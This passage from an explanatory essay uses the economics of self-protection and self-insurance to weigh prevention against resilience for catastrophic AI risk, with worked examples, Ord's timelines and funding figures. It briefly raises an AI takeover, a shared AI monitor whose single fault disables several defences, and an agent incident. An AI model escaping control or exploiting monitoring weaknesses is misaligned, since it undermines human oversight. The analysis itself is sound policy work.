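Critics have objected that extinction is the wrong measure, because smaller disasters are more likely and also do great harm. Suppose a contained catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a global one that people survive would kill 1 billion, and extinction would kill all 8 billion. With the same chances as before, the expected number of deaths is 180 million: 10 million from contained catastrophes, 90 million from global ones, and 80 million from extinction.

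| Chance that people halve | Reduction in expected deaths |
|---|---|
| c (a catastrophe happens) | 90 million |
| g (it becomes global) | 80 million |
| e (it causes extinction) | 35 million |

The earlier layers, prevention and response, have more value because they also prevent deaths in disasters that humanity would survive. Defenders of the formula agree that society should therefore put more into response, and especially prevention, than extinction risk alone would justify. The layers differ less in value if extinction, by ruling out future generations, counts as far worse than 8 billion deaths.

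The table compares the effects of halving different quantities without accounting for what each halving would cost. Halving the number of hacking attempts may cost far more than halving the damage, in which case it would still be better to spend the money on backups.

### Reducing the chance of a loss or its size

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker developed a more general way to make this choice. They called spending that makes a loss less likely self-protection, and spending that makes it smaller self-insurance. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) quotes another economist's view that their article may be "the first theoretical article on risk management". In computer security, *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) classes firewalls and phishing training as self-protection, and backups and disaster recovery as self-insurance.

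The simplest version concerns somebody who cares only about the average cost. Let x be the amount spent on protection and y the amount spent on self-insurance. The chance of the loss is p(x), which falls as x rises, and its size is L(y), which falls as y rises. The aim is to minimise the expected loss plus the spending:

p(x)L(y) + x + y

At the best combination, one more dollar of either kind lowers the expected loss by exactly a dollar. Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives:

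−p′(x)L(y) = 1

−p(x)L′(y) = 1

The left-hand side of the upper equation is the value of another dollar of protection. It includes L(y), so protection is worth less if the loss is already small. The left-hand side of the lower equation includes p(x), so self-insurance is worth less if the loss is already unlikely. Spending more on either one lowers the marginal value of the other at the rate p′(x)L′(y), which is positive because both derivatives are negative.

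For example, a hospital has a 20 per cent chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $10 million. Better access controls would halve the chance, and offline backups would reduce the damage to $2 million. Each measure costs $500,000 a year.

| Measure | Expected loss | Spending | Expected total | Total if an attack happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.0 million | $0 | $2.0 million | $10.0 million |
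| Access controls | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Backups | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $0.9 million | $2.5 million |
| Both | $0.2 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |

Access controls are worth buying alone. Once the hospital has backups, they would save only another $200,000, which is less than they cost.

The last column matters to a hospital that fears the worst case more than the average. Access controls make the worst case slightly worse, since the hospital pays for them and may suffer the attack anyway. This helps to explain a 1985 result that Chong mentions, in which greater risk aversion has a more consistent effect on self-insurance than on self-protection, so a more cautious person will not necessarily spend more on prevention.

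When people can choose how much to spend on prevention and resilience, it is often best to spend some on both. Suppose a power company has a 20 per cent chance of losing $100 million. Spending x million dollars on protection divides the chance by 1 + x, and spending y million on recovery divides the loss by 1 + y. The conditions above then give x = y and (1 + x)³ = 20, so the company should spend about $1.7 million on each. Its expected loss falls from $20 million to $2.7 million. If it could buy only protection, it would spend almost the same total, about $3.5 million, and still have an expected loss of $4.5 million.

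This works because the returns to each kind of spending diminish quickly enough. If the cost of halving the chance stayed the same each time, and so did the cost of halving the loss, the company should put all its money into whichever was cheaper to halve.

Chong notes that prevention and recovery compete if they need the same staff and budget, but that a security upgrade may provide information and equipment that make both cheaper. For instance, a hospital that lists all its computers in order to protect them also learns what it needs to back up.

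Targets can distort the balance between prevention and resilience. One common measure, Value-at-Risk, is the smallest loss that actual losses should exceed in no more than, say, 5 per cent of cases. If a hospital has a 4 per cent chance of losing $10 million, its Value-at-Risk is therefore zero. Chong proves that in this kind of model, someone minimising Value-at-Risk and spending never needs to combine protection with self-insurance. Tail Value-at-Risk, which averages the worst 5 per cent of cases, is $8 million here and can justify combining the two. A regulator who requires only that a disaster be sufficiently unlikely gives companies no reason to prepare for it.

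### One country with two budgets

Governments often give prevention and recovery to separate agencies. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) argues that this can lead to too little prevention. Its example is an imaginary island that floods every other year without dikes. Six-foot dikes would reduce this to once every 6 years, and fifteen-foot dikes to once every 11.

The government can also stockpile food, and dikes reduce how much it must set aside each dry year. To have 100 tonnes ready for each flood, it must set aside 100 tonnes every dry year without dikes, 20 tonnes with six-foot dikes and 10 with fifteen-foot dikes.

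Suppose the stockpile fully makes up for flood damage, and the agency in charge of dikes treats the price of stockpiling as fixed. A flood then leaves no one worse off, so the agency sees no benefit in preventing one and builds no dikes. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to give too much attention to insurance and too little to reducing the chance of disaster.

Kapoor and colleagues hold the opposite view of AI policy and consider resilience its most neglected part. The island model is weak evidence against them, because no country is close to fully protected from the damage AI could do. The model is a better argument for having one office look at both budgets. That office could notice, for example, that delaying the release of a dangerous AI model would also reduce the cost of emergency repairs.

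### Losses that nobody can replace

Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods with a market value. In 1977 the economists Cook and Graham argued that irreplaceable things need a separate theory. Money can replace a hospital's computers after an attack, but not a patient who died.

If spending on recovery cannot reduce the loss, L′(y) is zero and the condition for self-insurance can never hold, so all the money should go to protection. In the power company example, the best amount to spend on protection would be about $3.5 million for a loss of $100 million, $44 million for a loss of $10 billion, and $446 million for a loss of $1 trillion. The recommended spending grows without limit as the possible loss does.

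If a loss is unlimited, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth an unlimited amount, so the calculation can't help us choose between precautions. It is more helpful to compare how far each precaution lowers the chance of the permanent outcome, as in the formula p = c × g × e. Resilience can still matter by keeping a smaller harm from becoming permanent. For example, shutting down a dangerous AI system while it is still in one building would make a takeover less likely, though no less terrible if it happened.

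### Defences that fail together

Having several defences can give a false sense of security if they fail for the same reason. Suppose regulation and emergency response each fail 90 per cent of the time in bad worlds and 10 per cent of the time in good ones, and the two kinds of world are equally likely. Each defence fails half the time overall, so someone who assumed they were independent would expect both to fail 25 per cent of the time. Both would actually fail 41 per cent of the time, the average of 81 per cent in bad worlds and 1 per cent in good ones.

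The formula p = c × g × e remains correct in such cases, because g and e are the chances of failure once the earlier defences have failed. In this example, if regulation fails, there is a 90 per cent chance that the world is a bad one. Emergency response will then fail 82 per cent of the time, which gives 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The mistake is to estimate each defence separately, ignoring what we can learn about the world from the failure of the others.

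| Defences | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Regulation and response, if independent | 25% |
| Regulation and response, with the shared weakness | 41% |
| The same two plus another with that weakness | 36.5% |
| Regulation plus an equally reliable defence without it | 25% |
| Regulation and response, if bad worlds are half as likely | 21% |

Adding another defence with the same weakness achieves little. Choosing one that fails for different reasons, or tackling the shared cause, achieves much more.

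Prevention and resilience could fail for the same reason. Very fast progress in AI could make rules obsolete before officials finish writing them and leave hospitals too little time to repair their software. A weak government may be unable to enforce a licensing law or pay for backups. Defences may also depend on the same technology. If a company uses one AI model both to watch its agents and to restore its systems, a single fault in that model could disable both.

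Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken many defences, and leave open whether it is better to work on these or on particular dangers. Their example is the 1977 runway collision of two planes at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. An attack on another airport had diverted planes there, and the resulting congestion kept pilots from using the usual separate route for taxiing. They also warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, since the power cut could make it inaccessible.

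This is a reason to favour some measures that work with little warning and without a competent government during the emergency. For example, a hospital that has stocked respirators can hand them out even if the health ministry is in chaos.

### Planning without a date

The best division also depends on how much time is left. Ord's 2014 essay considered when to work on a distant risk, and his *Broad Timelines* argued in March 2026 that nobody knows how distant the risk from AI is. Because experts disagree so widely about AI timelines, Ord thinks planners should take a broad range of dates seriously instead of picking a short or long forecast.

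Ord's own median date for transformative AI is 2038. The term means roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10 per cent chance on either side. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

| Time a project needs | Chance that transformative AI arrives first | Value left if late work is worthless |
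|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 90% |
| 5 years | 20% | 80% |
| 12 years | 50% | 50% |

Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. The risk that the book comes too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise be twice as useful as the next-best project. The discount is much larger on Christiano's forecast. If there is an even chance of an AI takeover within three years, a project that takes three years to help prevent one loses about half its expected value.

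Neither steering nor resilience is always faster. Developers can stop penalising their models' written reasoning almost at once, and the United States barred federal funding for mirror organisms 19 months after scientists published their warning. But the Montreal Protocol dates from 1987, and rich countries' deadline for phasing out CFCs was 1996. A hospital might set up offline backups within months, but Bangladesh took decades to build its cyclone defences.

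Resilience work can also bring benefits before it is finished. If a programme secures 1,000 of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals each year, half will be safer after three years, even if the programme then ends. Three years of negotiating a treaty may protect nobody if the talks collapse. But some opportunities for steering disappear as a technology becomes established, while a hospital can usually still buy backups later.

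Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival of advanced AI than its probability alone would suggest, because people would be least ready then. But ministers may plan around whichever credible forecast they like best. Ord compares this to a mayor hearing that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is also a mistake, because certainty may come only when it is too late to do much.

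Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk undervalue projects that need five or more years, such as founding a research field or training people. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that the results come too late.

A later arrival would also mean a less familiar world, which by 2035 may have different leading AI companies, governments and core technology. Ord is therefore less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of today's world. A rule written for the current leading developers could be irrelevant by then, but a water company would still benefit from being able to operate its pumps by hand.

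### What funders have committed

Some recent commitments are large, but it is hard to tell how much of the money will go to prevention or resilience. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". The foundation had already committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, but Taylor did not say how that money would be divided between the two.

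The OpenAI Foundation also uses "resilience" loosely. Its resilience programme covers children's safety, biosecurity and research on making AI models safer, though much of that research is prevention. Other grants have little to do with prevention or resilience. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation gave $40.5 million to community groups in December 2025. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed 163 local nonprofits that would share $50 million.

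OpenAI made the clearest large commitment to resilience in September 2026, when its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion to help protect essential services around the world. The total includes subsidised access to OpenAI's models, training and technical support, so it is not all cash. Even $1 billion in cash would pay for only about 6 per cent of one year's extra security for American hospitals, schools and water systems, at the $100,000 each assumed earlier. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million for Project Glasswing was free use of its model rather than cash.

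Independent AI safety research operates on a smaller scale. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan also reports that a possible further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. If safety research came to rely on that money, a fall in AI companies' share prices could cut many groups' funding at once.

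Governments made earlier commitments too. In 2023 Britain promised £100 million to the taskforce that later became AISI. In 2021 the United States set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments, which helps against attacks whether or not they involve AI.

These figures cannot be added up to give a total for the field, because they mix cash with services and cover different periods. They also leave out spending by most governments, by AI companies on internal safety research, and by hospitals and utilities on their own defences.

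A funder choosing its next grant needs to know what extra money would achieve more than it needs to know the world total. For backups, it could test this by asking a sample of hospitals, without warning, to restore their records before and after they receive a grant. It has no comparable test for the chance of an AI takeover, so it would have to rely on expert judgement.
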